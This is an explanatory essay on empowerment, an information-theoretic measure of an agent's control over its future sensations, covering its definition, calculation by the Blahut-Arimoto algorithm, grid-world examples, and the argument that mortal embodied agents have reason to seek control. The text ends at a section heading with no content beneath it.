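# Empowerment as an intrinsic drive: control over future states, bodily needs and the will to power

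## Agents, rewards and bodily needs: the background

Empowerment measures, in bits of information, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent will later sense. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out, such as a bacterium, a person, a robot or a simulated creature on a grid. Because the measure involves no task or goal, empowerment could be a very general motive that pushes an agent towards situations where its actions make a difference. This raises the question of whether an agent with no assigned task, only a body that can fail, would have reason to seek control over its future, and what it would then do.

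Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed empowerment as a general-purpose alternative to the utility functions that engineers design by hand for each system. Their later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), treats it as a measure of the options that are both available and visible to an organism. In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Polani, argue that an agent whose body can break down has reason to maximise empowerment, because control over the future protects its ability to meet later bodily needs. The first version of the paper named this pursuit after Nietzsche's will to power. Engineers also use empowerment as a training signal. The agents in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) learn to estimate their own empowerment and treat the estimate as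 their reward.

### The agent loop and the reward sum

Christov-Moore and colleagues describe an agent as three parts in a loop. A sensor turns the state of the world, meaning its full configuration at one moment, into an observation. The observation often holds less information than the state. A policy maps the observation to a choice, possibly with some randomness. An actuator, such as a motor or a muscle, turns the choice into an action. The action changes how likely each possible next state is, and the loop repeats.

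The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of convention. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on learning agents, count everything the agent cannot change at will as environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and sensing hardware lie outside the agent, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton. Christov-Moore and colleagues draw the boundary further out and treat everything inside it, including the agent's policy, as also part of the world's state. This matters for an agent with a body because events in the world can then damage the machinery that chooses its actions.

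Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and it learns to raise the sum of the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for less. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

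where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.39 to the sum, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it adds about 0.91. A discount factor near 1 therefore makes for a far-sighted agent, which will give up something now to keep later rewards within reach.

Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. Its controller distinguishes two charge levels, high and low. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base and recharge. Searching yields more cans than waiting but drains the battery. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

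A robot with these rewards may well learn to recharge in time, and so might appear to look after itself. It does this only because of the penalty of 3 that the designer wrote in. If the penalty were zero, the robot would gain nothing by going to the charger, because in this example the rescue also refills the battery. It could keep searching until the power ran out with no penalty, and might find a few more cans.

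### Bodies that can fail

Living things rely on homeostasis rather than on penalties written by a designer. Homeostasis keeps bodily variables such as energy or temperature within the range the organism needs to survive. A person in a cold room shivers, fetches a sweater and shuts the window, and stops making the effort once warm. Klyubin and colleagues point out that homeostasis gives an organism local guidance about how to act, without requiring it to work out the consequences for its whole life. They add that the mechanism is simple and universal, but the variables it regulates evolved separately in different groups of organisms, so anyone building homeostasis into a machine must again choose them by hand.

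Pain works in a similar way. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) observe in *Empowerment* that an animal that touches a fire withdraws because it feels pain, not because it has calculated how burns affect its chances of survival. Pain is a proxy, a signal that is easy to read and usually tracks what matters for survival. Most organisms could not do the full calculation, so they depend on such proxies.

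The proxies guard against terminal states, which the agent cannot leave whatever it does. Christov-Moore and colleagues use a glass jar to illustrate the idea. Anyone can take the lid off and put it back, but if the jar breaks, undoing the damage takes far more work than causing it did. Death is the extreme case, because no reasonable amount of time or energy can bring the agent back. Terminal states in reinforcement learning are usually milder. A game or a run through a maze ends, and the learner starts again. The can-collecting robot has no terminal states, since somebody always comes to rescue it.

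A mortal agent is one that can permanently enter a terminal state and that drifts towards one unless it acts, because bodies cool, batteries leak and joints wear. Christov-Moore and colleagues use "integrity" for how well an agent avoids terminal states, and "homeostasis" for any active upkeep of integrity. This is broader than the textbook sense of homeostasis because it specifies the goal of avoiding terminal states, but not which variables the agent must monitor to achieve it.

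Mortality also makes learning harder. Trial and error works well when errors do little harm, but an agent cannot learn from its own death. In *Empowerment*, a companion to their first paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv ask how animals can explore at all when a single mistake may be fatal. The usual answer is that evolution has biased each species towards some behaviours and away from others. They doubt that this is enough, since populations are finite and often small, and an individual's death is very crude feedback. They hypothesise that some more general signal, which an individual could follow during its own lifetime, helps it to survive.

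### Drives without a task

The idea that animals act on motives other than bodily need is older than the computer models. In the middle of the twentieth century, the dominant theory, associated with the psychologist Clark Hull, held that animals work to reduce physiological imbalances. In *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014) trace the term "intrinsic motivation" to the finding that rhesus monkeys kept handling mechanical puzzles for long periods without reward, which did not fit this theory. Other monkeys learned to perform actions that only gave them access to a window where they could watch other monkeys.

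For an artificial agent, an intrinsic drive is a motive it can compute from its own relation to its surroundings, without an external task reward. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two students, one who does the mathematics homework because it is interesting and another who does it for the grade.

Hunger is hard to place in this scheme because it arises inside the body, yet psychologists tend to class it as an extrinsic motive. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, an experiment with human adults, lists food and the avoidance of pain as typical extrinsic outcomes. Aubret and colleagues separate the reason for an action from the place where the reward arises. Someone who eats because of hunger has an internal reward and an extrinsic reason. A homeostatic need is therefore different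 from an intrinsic drive. The argument from embodiment is that an agent with homeostatic needs has good grounds for acquiring an intrinsic drive.

Intrinsic drives come in at least two families, which are easily lumped together as "curiosity". One family rewards the agent for finding things out. A novelty drive, for example, favours states the agent has rarely visited, while a drive for learning progress favours situations in which the agent's predictions are improving. Another family, which includes empowerment, rewards the agent for being able to bring things about. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) imagine a child with two new toys, one that lights up whenever the child presses a button and one that flickers at random. Both toys are novel, but the child can control only the one with the button.

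The flickering toy is a version of the "noisy TV problem", in which a curious agent fixates on a source of randomness that it can neither learn nor influence. Mantiuk and colleagues built something like it into a small grid world. Some cells held lava, which killed the agent, and others held ice, on which it slipped unpredictably. The agent started in a corner, and the way out led through a gap between walls and lava. Each version of the agent followed one drive or a combination of drives, and was run five times for 10,000 steps each.

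The agent that sought information discovered the most cells, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn a pattern that was not there and slid into the lava. The agent that sought only empowerment never died, but it stayed where it started. When the researchers added the two rewards together, the agent explored most of the grid and backed away from uncontrollable places once it had recognised them.

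Some of that stillness comes from the set-up. The agent measured its control only one step ahead, and it assumed that every outcome of an untried action was about equally likely, so places it had not visited looked uncontrollable. A second agent, which learned its own model of the world from images, covered the starting room using empowerment alone, but it also failed to get through the gap. Salge and colleagues had long before identified a more general limitation that does not depend on these details. Empowerment ranks the situations that an agent already understands, and it gives an agent with plenty of control and little knowledge no reason to learn more. They therefore describe it as a complement to the curiosity drives.

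There is also some evidence from people. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, let adults and children play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective and no visible score. Players who unlocked more of the game's achievements also had higher empowerment and visited a greater variety of states. Information gain showed no such link. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. This is a correlation, and the way empowerment was calculated slightly inflates it. The calculation treats anything a player has not tried as uncontrollable and adds up control over all states, so a player who tries more things will tend to score higher whatever the motive.

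### Coins, switches and channels

Empowerment takes its arithmetic from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study the transmission of messages. Three quantities are enough to follow it.

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about an outcome before seeing it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

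Mutual information is how much of that uncertainty goes away when you learn something else. Suppose someone in another room sets a lamp's switch up or down with equal odds, and you see only the lamp. If the wiring is sound, you can tell the switch's position from the lamp, and the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. If a fault makes the lamp do the opposite one time in ten, it falls to about 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers independently of the switch, the mutual information is 0.

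These figures depend on how people use the switch. If everybody leaves it up all year, the lamp never changes, so the mutual information is 0 even though the wiring is perfect. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any pattern of use could achieve, so the working switch has a capacity of 1 bit whether or not anyone touches it. Klyubin and colleagues also stress that mutual information is symmetric, whereas capacity has a direction, from cause to effect. The switch is as informative about the lamp as the lamp is about the switch, so mutual information cannot be used to tell which of them drives the other. Capacity has a direction because it assumes that someone is free to set the input.

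In empowerment, the agent's possible actions take the place of the switch, and its own later sensor readings take the place of the lamp. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has no control, so its capacity is 0 bits. If it can reliably bring about either of two readings, its capacity is 1 bit, even if it never uses that choice. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death the same way, because once a predator has eaten the agent, every action has the same effect and the capacity drops to zero.

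## Empowerment defined and calculated

The switch and the lamp already contain most of the definition. But an agent can usually act several times before it checks the result, and the same body has more control in some places than in others, so the measure also needs a number of steps and a starting point. Klyubin and colleagues define *n*-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel that runs from a sequence of *n* actions to the sensor reading after the last of them. For an agent that starts in a known state, this is

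$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world at the start. $A$ stands for the sequence of $n$ actions, and a small $a$ for one particular sequence. $S'$ is the later sensor reading, and a small $s'$ is one particular reading. $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each sequence, and $n$ is the horizon. The mutual information, written out, is

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=\sum_a p(a)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{p(s'\mid s)}$$

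The term $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of a reading after a given action sequence. It depends on the agent's body and surroundings, and the agent cannot choose it. The term $p(s'\mid s)$ is the average of this probability over all sequences, weighted by $p(a)$. If a reading is equally likely whatever the agent does, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the reading carries no information about the actions. The maximum is taken only over $p(a)$.

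The mutual information equals the entropy of the later reading minus the entropy that remains once the agent's actions are known. An agent therefore has high empowerment where many different readings are possible and each follows predictably from its actions.

The sequences must also be free of outside influence. If someone takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark, carrying it will predict rain but have no effect on the weather. To exclude such correlations, Klyubin and colleagues imagine removing the agent's controller and driving its body with a random source independent of everything else. Any correlation between that source and the later readings must then come through the actions.

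### Counting cells on a grid

In a world without chance, empowerment can be calculated by counting the outcomes an agent can reach. Each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the outcome, and empowerment is the highest entropy the outcomes can have. Entropy is highest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about.

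In a simple example, an agent on a square grid can move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. From an open cell it can reach five cells in one step, including the one it is in, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In the corner of a room, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is. It can reach only three cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

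With two steps the agent has 25 sequences, but many end in the same cell, as north then east and east then north do. The 25 sequences reach 13 cells from an open cell, which gives 3.70 bits of empowerment, and 6 cells from the corner, which gives 2.58 bits. For an open grid, Klyubin and colleagues give the formula log₂(2*n*² + 2*n* + 1). At ten steps there are nearly ten million sequences but only 221 reachable cells, or 7.79 bits. Long horizons take a lot of computation because the number of sequences grows fivefold with each step, while empowerment grows slowly.

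### Adding noise

Most real actions sometimes fail, and the faulty switch from the last section shows how to account for this. The lamp's state has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain for someone who knows the switch's position. The difference is the switch's empowerment of 0.53 bits, so a fault rate of 10% removes almost half of the control.

The same calculation applies to the grid. If each of the five moves from an icy open cell succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise produces one of the other four results at random, the capacity falls from 2.32 bits to 1.20. A dry corner has 1.58 bits, so an agent that measures its control one step ahead should prefer the corner, even though it could reach more cells from the ice.

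Noise also keeps the measure finite. In a continuous world without noise, the slightest difference in force would put a robot in a slightly different position, so every action would count as a separate option. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, point out that empowerment would be at its maximum everywhere. They add a little random noise to their simulations, which can represent the limited precision of a real robot's motors or sensors. The size of that noise determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different.

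### Why the maximum, and not an average

Assuming that the agent tries every action equally often would make mutual information easier to calculate but give the wrong answer, as Jung and colleagues explain. In their example, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and one leads to another. If all actions are equally likely, the outcome is nearly always the same, and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats, even though the agent can choose between two outcomes. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, when the agent takes the unusual action half the time. Adding another thousand actions that lead to the common state would further lower the mutual information for equally likely actions but leave the capacity at 1 bit.

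Their second example, which matters more for an agent that can die, is a small world with three states and two actions. State 3 is a dead end that the agent can never leave. In state 2, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other sends it to state 3. One step ahead from state 2, the capacity and the value under equal probabilities are both 1 bit. Five steps ahead, 31 of the 32 possible action sequences lead to the dead end, so the value under equal probabilities drops to about 0.2 bits. The capacity stays at 1 bit because the maximizing distribution gives half of its probability to the only sequence that avoids the dead end. In state 3, both values are 0 at every horizon.

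Using capacity therefore assumes that the agent is perfectly competent. A state can score well even if nearly every way of acting there is fatal, as long as some are not. The 1 bit in state 2 is the choice between surviving and not surviving. The calculation treats the fall into the dead end as an outcome like any other, and the loss appears only in the value of the dead end itself. An agent has a reason to keep away from the edge if it compares the empowerment of the states it could go to next, but not if it looks only at its present empowerment.

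### Finding the maximum: the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When outcomes are uncertain, counting no longer works, and one must search for the best $p(a)$. The usual method is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It requires known or learned probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ and runs as follows.

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Using these probabilities, work out how often each reading would occur overall.
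3. Score each sequence by how far its own outcomes stand out from that overall pattern: $d(a)=\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{p(s'\mid s)}$.
4. Average the scores, weighted by the current probabilities. This is the current estimate of the capacity. Stop if it has barely changed since the last round.
5. Multiply the probability of each sequence by $2^{d(a)}$, rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

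Sequences with distinctive results gain weight, and those that duplicate others lose it. In the example of the 100 actions, the one action with a different outcome starts with a probability of 0.01 and a score of log₂ 100, so step 5 multiplies its weight by 100 and brings it to 1. The other 99 actions have scores near zero, and their weights also add up to 1. After rescaling, each outcome has half of the probability, so the algorithm finds the answer in one round, as it does in any world without chance.

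The calculation takes longer when outcomes are noisy. Suppose an agent faces a stiff door that stays shut if the agent waits and opens half the time if it pushes. When both actions are equally probable, the door ends up open a quarter of the time, waiting scores 0.42 bits, pushing scores 0.21, and the capacity estimate is their average, 0.31. Waiting gains weight because its result is reliable, and the probability of pushing falls to 0.46. Over further rounds, that probability settles at 0.40 and the capacity at 0.32 bits. Both actions then have the same score, so shifting weight between them can't raise the estimate further.

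The starting probabilities can be unequal, but none may be zero. Salge and colleagues note that an action that starts at zero stays there, because the algorithm updates each probability by multiplying it. If every action starts above zero, the estimate always converges to the true capacity. The classic guarantee is that the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds. Fasoulakis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, proved that a good approximation takes far fewer rounds than this guarantee suggests.

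The obstacle, though, is usually the number of sequences rather than the number of rounds. In the version that Jung and colleagues use for continuous worlds, the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, which grows exponentially with the horizon. Salge and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to keep only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and build longer ones from their endpoints. For large worlds, researchers have mostly used approximations. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the channel as linear with Gaussian noise, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* estimates empowerment from learned skills.

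### What the agent does with the number

The algorithm returns a distribution over actions as well as a value. The distribution serves only to score the agent's current state, as Salge and colleagues stress. The agent works out how it could affect the world from that state and need not carry out any of the actions. At the stiff door, the distribution gives pushing a probability of 40%, but an agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to push the door at all.

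An agent's empowerment score assumes the best possible choice of actions, so behaving differently in the same state cannot improve it. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* that an agent can raise its empowerment only by moving to more empowered states. That holds for a fixed body, but Klyubin and colleagues add that an agent, or evolution acting on its lineage, can also change its sensors and actuators.

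The simplest agent of this kind looks one move ahead. It predicts the state each action would lead to, calculates the empowerment there, and takes the action that leads to the highest value. Suppose such an agent starts in the corner of a large empty room and measures empowerment over two steps. The corner has 2.58 bits, the neighbouring cell along the wall has 3.00, the cell diagonally inward from the corner has 3.46, and the cell one step further in has 3.58. After four moves the agent is two cells away from both walls, with 3.70 bits. Every cell further in has the same value, so moving there would not increase its empowerment.

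Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment in a standard test problem, in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four marked locations and delivers them to another. Moves go astray 20% of the time. The middle of the grid generally scored high and the corners low. But a marked location where a passenger was waiting scored higher than it otherwise would, as did the cells up to two steps away. Once the passenger was in the taxi, the same was true of the destination and the cells around it. These places scored higher because the pick-up and drop-off actions have an effect only there. A taxi driver would also need to visit them, though nobody had told the agent that its job was to carry passengers.

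An agent that always takes the next step with the highest empowerment can get stuck at a local maximum. *Scaling Empowered Agents* therefore uses empowerment as the reward in the discounted sum from the background section, so the agent maximises the expected value of $\mathcal{E}(s_0)+\gamma\,\mathcal{E}(s_1)+\gamma^2\mathcal{E}(s_2)+\cdots$ over its whole path. With $\gamma$ close to 1, it will cross a stretch of low empowerment, such as a narrow corridor, to reach a place with higher empowerment.

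### What the agent can sense

Empowerment includes only influence that the agent's own sensors can detect. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a patient who can make a particular neuron fire, as a neurosurgeon can observe. If the patient never notices any result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Similarly, turning a page with the left or right hand counts as one option if the agent senses only which page is showing, and as two if it also feels its hands.

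They tested how sensing affects empowerment on a grid with a box in the middle. The agent could make five moves, and they varied whether it could push the box and whether its sensor reported where the box was. Far from the box, five-step empowerment was log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, in every condition. The table gives the range across the whole grid.

| | The box is fixed | The agent can push the box |
|---|---|---|
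| **The agent senses only its own position** | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| **The agent also senses the box** | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so it slightly lowers the empowerment of the cells around it. Seeing the box makes no difference, because the agent can never change what it sees. If the agent can see a box it can push, empowerment is highest around the box, because different routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent cannot see the box, empowerment is the same as in an empty grid, even though the agent pushes the box just as much.

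The choice of sensor can therefore determine what an empowered agent seeks. *Scaling Empowered Agents* trains agents in a fast version of the survival game Crafter and calculates empowerment over the inventory alone, leaving out health, hunger and thirst. If these were included, the agent would gain empowerment from being able to set its health precisely, which includes being able to lower it. The restriction is sensible, but it is a judgement about which variables matter. Klyubin and colleagues had hoped to avoid such judgements when they criticised hand-picked homeostatic variables.

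An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows about its current state. On many staircases, two switches control one light, and whether "up" means on or off depends on the other switch. Someone who knows the other switch's position has 1 bit of control over the light, but someone who doesn't know it and hasn't looked at the light has 0 bits, because flipping the switch is as likely to turn the light on as off. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that knowing more about the current state never lowers empowerment on average. An agent with a poor model of its world will also misjudge its own control, because it can only estimate its empowerment from that model, while the true value depends on the world.

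### How far ahead to look

*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) describes the time horizon as the essential free parameter of empowerment. If the horizon is too short, empowerment can be the same in a confined space as in an open one. In the middle of a closed room of three by three cells, an agent can make all five moves freely, so its one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits, the same as in an open field. At two steps, empowerment is 3.17 bits in the room and 3.70 in the field. At ten steps, it is still 3.17 bits in the room but 7.79 in the field.

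A very long horizon has a different drawback, because it can give every state the same empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment in a maze of ten by ten cells. At one step, the values ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and reflected only the number of walls next to each cell. At five steps they ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, and at ten from 4.50 to 6.41, with the highest values in cells close to most of the maze. If the horizon were long enough for the agent to reach every cell from every other, all 100 cells would have an empowerment of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

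An agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another, a problem Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Too much sensing has the same effect, because if the agent's sensor recorded every action it had taken, each sequence of actions would leave a different reading and all places would score the same. Empowerment therefore distinguishes between situations only for an agent with limits, which at least suits creatures with bodies. But someone must set those limits, and Salge and colleagues leave open how to choose them.

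Newer work often replaces the fixed number of steps with a random one. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how many steps ahead the agent's state is read, on average one step at $\gamma=0.5$ and 19 at $\gamma=0.95$. They tested both values on grids with a wall down the middle and a narrow door in it. At $\gamma=0.5$, the cells with the highest empowerment could be in the middle of either half. At $\gamma=0.95$, they moved with the door, because an agent standing there can quickly get deep into either side.

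### Fixed sequences and policies that react

In the original definition, the agent chooses all *n* actions in advance and carries them out without feedback, which engineers call open-loop control. In closed-loop control, each action can depend on what the agent has sensed so far, as in nearly all animal behaviour.

The distinction often makes little difference without chance, since the agent can foresee everything it will sense, but it can make a large difference with chance. Suppose a gust of wind blows an agent one place to the left or right, with equal odds, and the agent must then take one step to the left or right itself. If it chooses its step beforehand, "left" takes it either back to its starting point or two places to the left, and "right" takes it either back to its starting point or two places to the right. Half the time the agent ends up where it started, and its position there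 gives no information about its choice, so open-loop empowerment is 0.5 bits. If the agent can feel the wind before it steps, it can plan to step against the wind, which always returns it to the start, or with the wind, which always takes it two places away. These two plans never lead to the same place, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

Allowing feedback can never lower empowerment, because a fixed sequence of actions is also a policy, one that ignores what the agent senses, so allowing all policies only adds candidates for the maximum. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use this argument for a version that allows feedback and counts the whole path instead of only the endpoint. They replace ordinary mutual information with directed information, because actions affect states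 and states affect later actions. Directed information adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already revealed.

Counting paths instead of final cells raises the value on the open grid from 3.70 bits to 4.64, because all 25 two-step sequences trace different paths even where they end in the same cell. Here again, whether going north and then east differs from going east and then north depends on what one decides to measure.

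Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that including feedback would make little difference in most settings and would require much more computation. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani have since developed a version that includes it, in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (2025). They tested the method on a racing task, among others, and report that it copes better with noise in delicate situations. It also let them carry solutions over from a predictable problem to a noisy and sometimes adversarial variant, through what they call "empowerment cushioning". Such situations matter most for a creature whose body may fail, because an open-loop calculation, which ignores feedback, undervalues any place where safety depends on correcting mistakes in time.

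### Being in control and exerting control

Empowerment as described so far concerns what an agent could do from a given state. Researchers now call this potential empowerment, to distinguish it from effective empowerment, the influence that a particular set of skills actually exerts. Ji and colleagues trace the distinction to Capdepuy's *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010) and note that later researchers have sometimes confused the two.

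A hill that is easier to walk down than up illustrates the difference between potential and effective empowerment. A hiker on the summit can choose among many trails, so a hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there. A hiker who seeks effective empowerment walks down. Each skill follows a different trail, so anyone who sees where the hiker ends up can tell which skill was used.

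Suppose eight trails lead from the summit, each to a different village, and the hiker picks one of eight skills at random. If each skill takes the hiker down a different trail, their effective empowerment from the summit is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If all eight take the hiker down the north trail, it is 0 bits, because the hiker always arrives in the same village. The potential empowerment of the summit is at least 3 bits in both cases, because all eight trails are still available.

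Ji and colleagues make the distinction exact. Let $Z$ be the skill, drawn at random with equal odds, $\pi$ the policy that carries out each skill, $s$ the starting state, and $S_+$ the state at a random later moment. Then

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{eff}}(s,\pi)=I_{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s),\qquad \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{pot}}(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{eff}}(s,\pi)$$

Effective empowerment rates a set of skills from a given state, and potential empowerment rates the state itself. These skills react to what the agent senses along the way, so the definition is closed-loop, and the values differ somewhat from those of the original formula.

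Exerting control can also reduce potential empowerment, because using one option often means giving up others. Halfway down the north trail, the hiker is exerting control, but the other seven villages are now a hard climb away. An agent that cares only about potential empowerment would stay on the summit unless something such as hunger gave it a reason to go down to a village. Ji and colleagues have also proved theorems about which states resemble the summit and how well they prepare an agent for later tasks.

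Potential empowerment is a maximum, so what an agent achieves with a particular set of skills can equal but not exceed it. An agent that judges places by its own skills will therefore tend to underrate places it has not yet learned to use. For example, a hiker who knows only the north trail would see no choice of route at the summit, even if other trails lead down from it.

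## Why a mortal agent would seek control: the argument step by step

The definition of empowerment lets us calculate that the hiker on the summit has 3 bits of it, but it does not explain why the hiker, or any other agent, should want any. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, the retitled February 2026 revision of a paper by Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), offers a reason in a six-step argument that starts from the body.

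1. The agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the world, so events in the world can change or break them.
2. The agent drifts towards terminal states, such as death, unless it spends energy to stay out of them.
3. An agent that is to persist therefore needs a homeostatic drive, which keeps it away from terminal states.
4. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so empowerment there is zero.
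5. More empowerment therefore goes, in expectation, with more integrity, which is the ability to avoid terminal states.
6. An agent that must last a long time in an unpredictable world should therefore maximise its empowerment.

The paper then argues that such agents could come to care for one another. It proposes a framework and reports no experiments of its own, but it lists ways to build simulated bodies that wear out, such as a camera whose sharpness depends on the agent's energy store or joints that sometimes stop working.

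### The terms

The names of the first two steps are terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. He used "being-in-the-world" to describe how people exist, already involved with things and places instead of looking on from outside. Christov-Moore and colleagues use it to mean that an agent is part of its environment. Heidegger's "being-towards-death" concerns how people live with the possibility of their own death. In the paper it means that an agent could at any time enter a state from which it cannot recover, which is true even of a robot that understands nothing about death. Christov-Moore and colleagues call the term a "useful mnemonic" and make no metaphysical claim for it, so their argument does not depend on a correct reading of Heidegger.

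Four further terms describe how a body can fail. The examples imagine a delivery robot that works beside a canal.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | States of the world can change how the agent's sensors, policy or actuators work | Frost blurs the robot's camera |
| **Integrity** | The agent's ability to avoid terminal states, given its present sensors, policy and actuators | The robot keeps out of the canal |
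| **Health** | The probability that the agent will maintain its integrity over some period | The robot has a 95% chance of getting through the winter |
| **Vulnerability** | How far changes to the sensors, policy or actuators make a terminal state more likely | A blurred camera makes a fall into the canal more likely |

Under the paper's definition, an agent loses its integrity once a terminal state is inevitable, which can happen before it dies. A skydiver whose parachutes have both failed is still alive but has no integrity left.

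The paper's definition of empowerment is looser than channel capacity, the definition measured in bits. Its glossary describes empowerment as the influence of an agent's actions on future states, plus the expected accuracy of the agent's predictions about what it will observe. Channel capacity has no separate term for prediction, and predictability affects it only because it falls when the results of actions are uncertain.

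### A body inside the world

Every physical agent is part of the physical world, but agents differ in how much of them the world can change. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that the environment affects even a conventional simulated agent in one way, since rewards change its policy as it learns. But the environment usually can't damage its senses or its repertoire of actions. A simulated agent that has to collect some resource to keep its eyesight is more embodied, and one that can grow or lose limbs is more embodied still. Living organisms are the most embodied, because the world can rearrange every part of them. They also benefit from this, since a creature that nothing could change would be unable to adapt to new conditions.

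Only some kinds of damage to an agent reduce its empowerment. A blurred camera or a jammed wheel lowers the capacity of the channel from actions to sensors, but damage to the policy does not, because Klyubin and colleagues' definition leaves out the agent's controller and measures what the best possible choice of actions could achieve. If the hiker on the summit has a concussion and can no longer read a map, eight trails still lead down, so the summit's potential empowerment is still 3 bits, though the hiker's effective empowerment may be close to zero. An agent that guarded only its potential empowerment would protect its eyes and legs but might neglect its judgement, unless it could foresee where impaired judgement would lead it. The paper counts the policy among the parts that can fail, so its argument seems to need effective empowerment as well, though it does not draw the distinction.

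### From drifting to striving

The claim that bodies drift towards breakdown rests on the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of the universe cannot decrease. An organism can maintain its order for a while, but only if it keeps drawing energy from outside.

The paper treats terminality as relative to the agent. A robot that has stopped working is in a terminal state even if someone may repair it later, because the robot itself can do nothing to bring the repair about. A robot with a reliable repair service is still a doubtful example of a mortal agent, because its designers could reasonably build the repair into its model of the world, as Sutton and Barto did for their can-collecting robot.

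The step from drifting to having a drive is weaker. Mortality determines what an agent must do to last, but does not supply the motive to do it. A leaking boat sinks without any urge to bail itself out. Christov-Moore and colleagues fill the gap by describing embodied agents as autopoietic, a biological term for systems that continually regenerate themselves. They also treat a striving to persist as fundamental, citing Spinoza's conatus, a priority that Nietzsche's will to power was meant to overturn. Their account therefore assumes the drive instead of deriving it from mortality, since an agent that strives to persist will of course act to preserve itself.

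Natural selection offers another explanation of why a mortal agent would try to stay alive, since lineages whose members made no effort to do so would mostly have died out. But the drive it supports is somewhat different, because selection favours leaving descendants, sometimes at the expense of survival. A Pacific salmon, for example, swims upstream to spawn and dies soon afterwards. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, add that evolution can favour a motive that helps on average, even if it reliably does harm in certain circumstances. In a machine, a designer has to install the drive. The argument is therefore best read as conditional: if an agent is to keep itself going, it has reason to seek control.

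### No control after death

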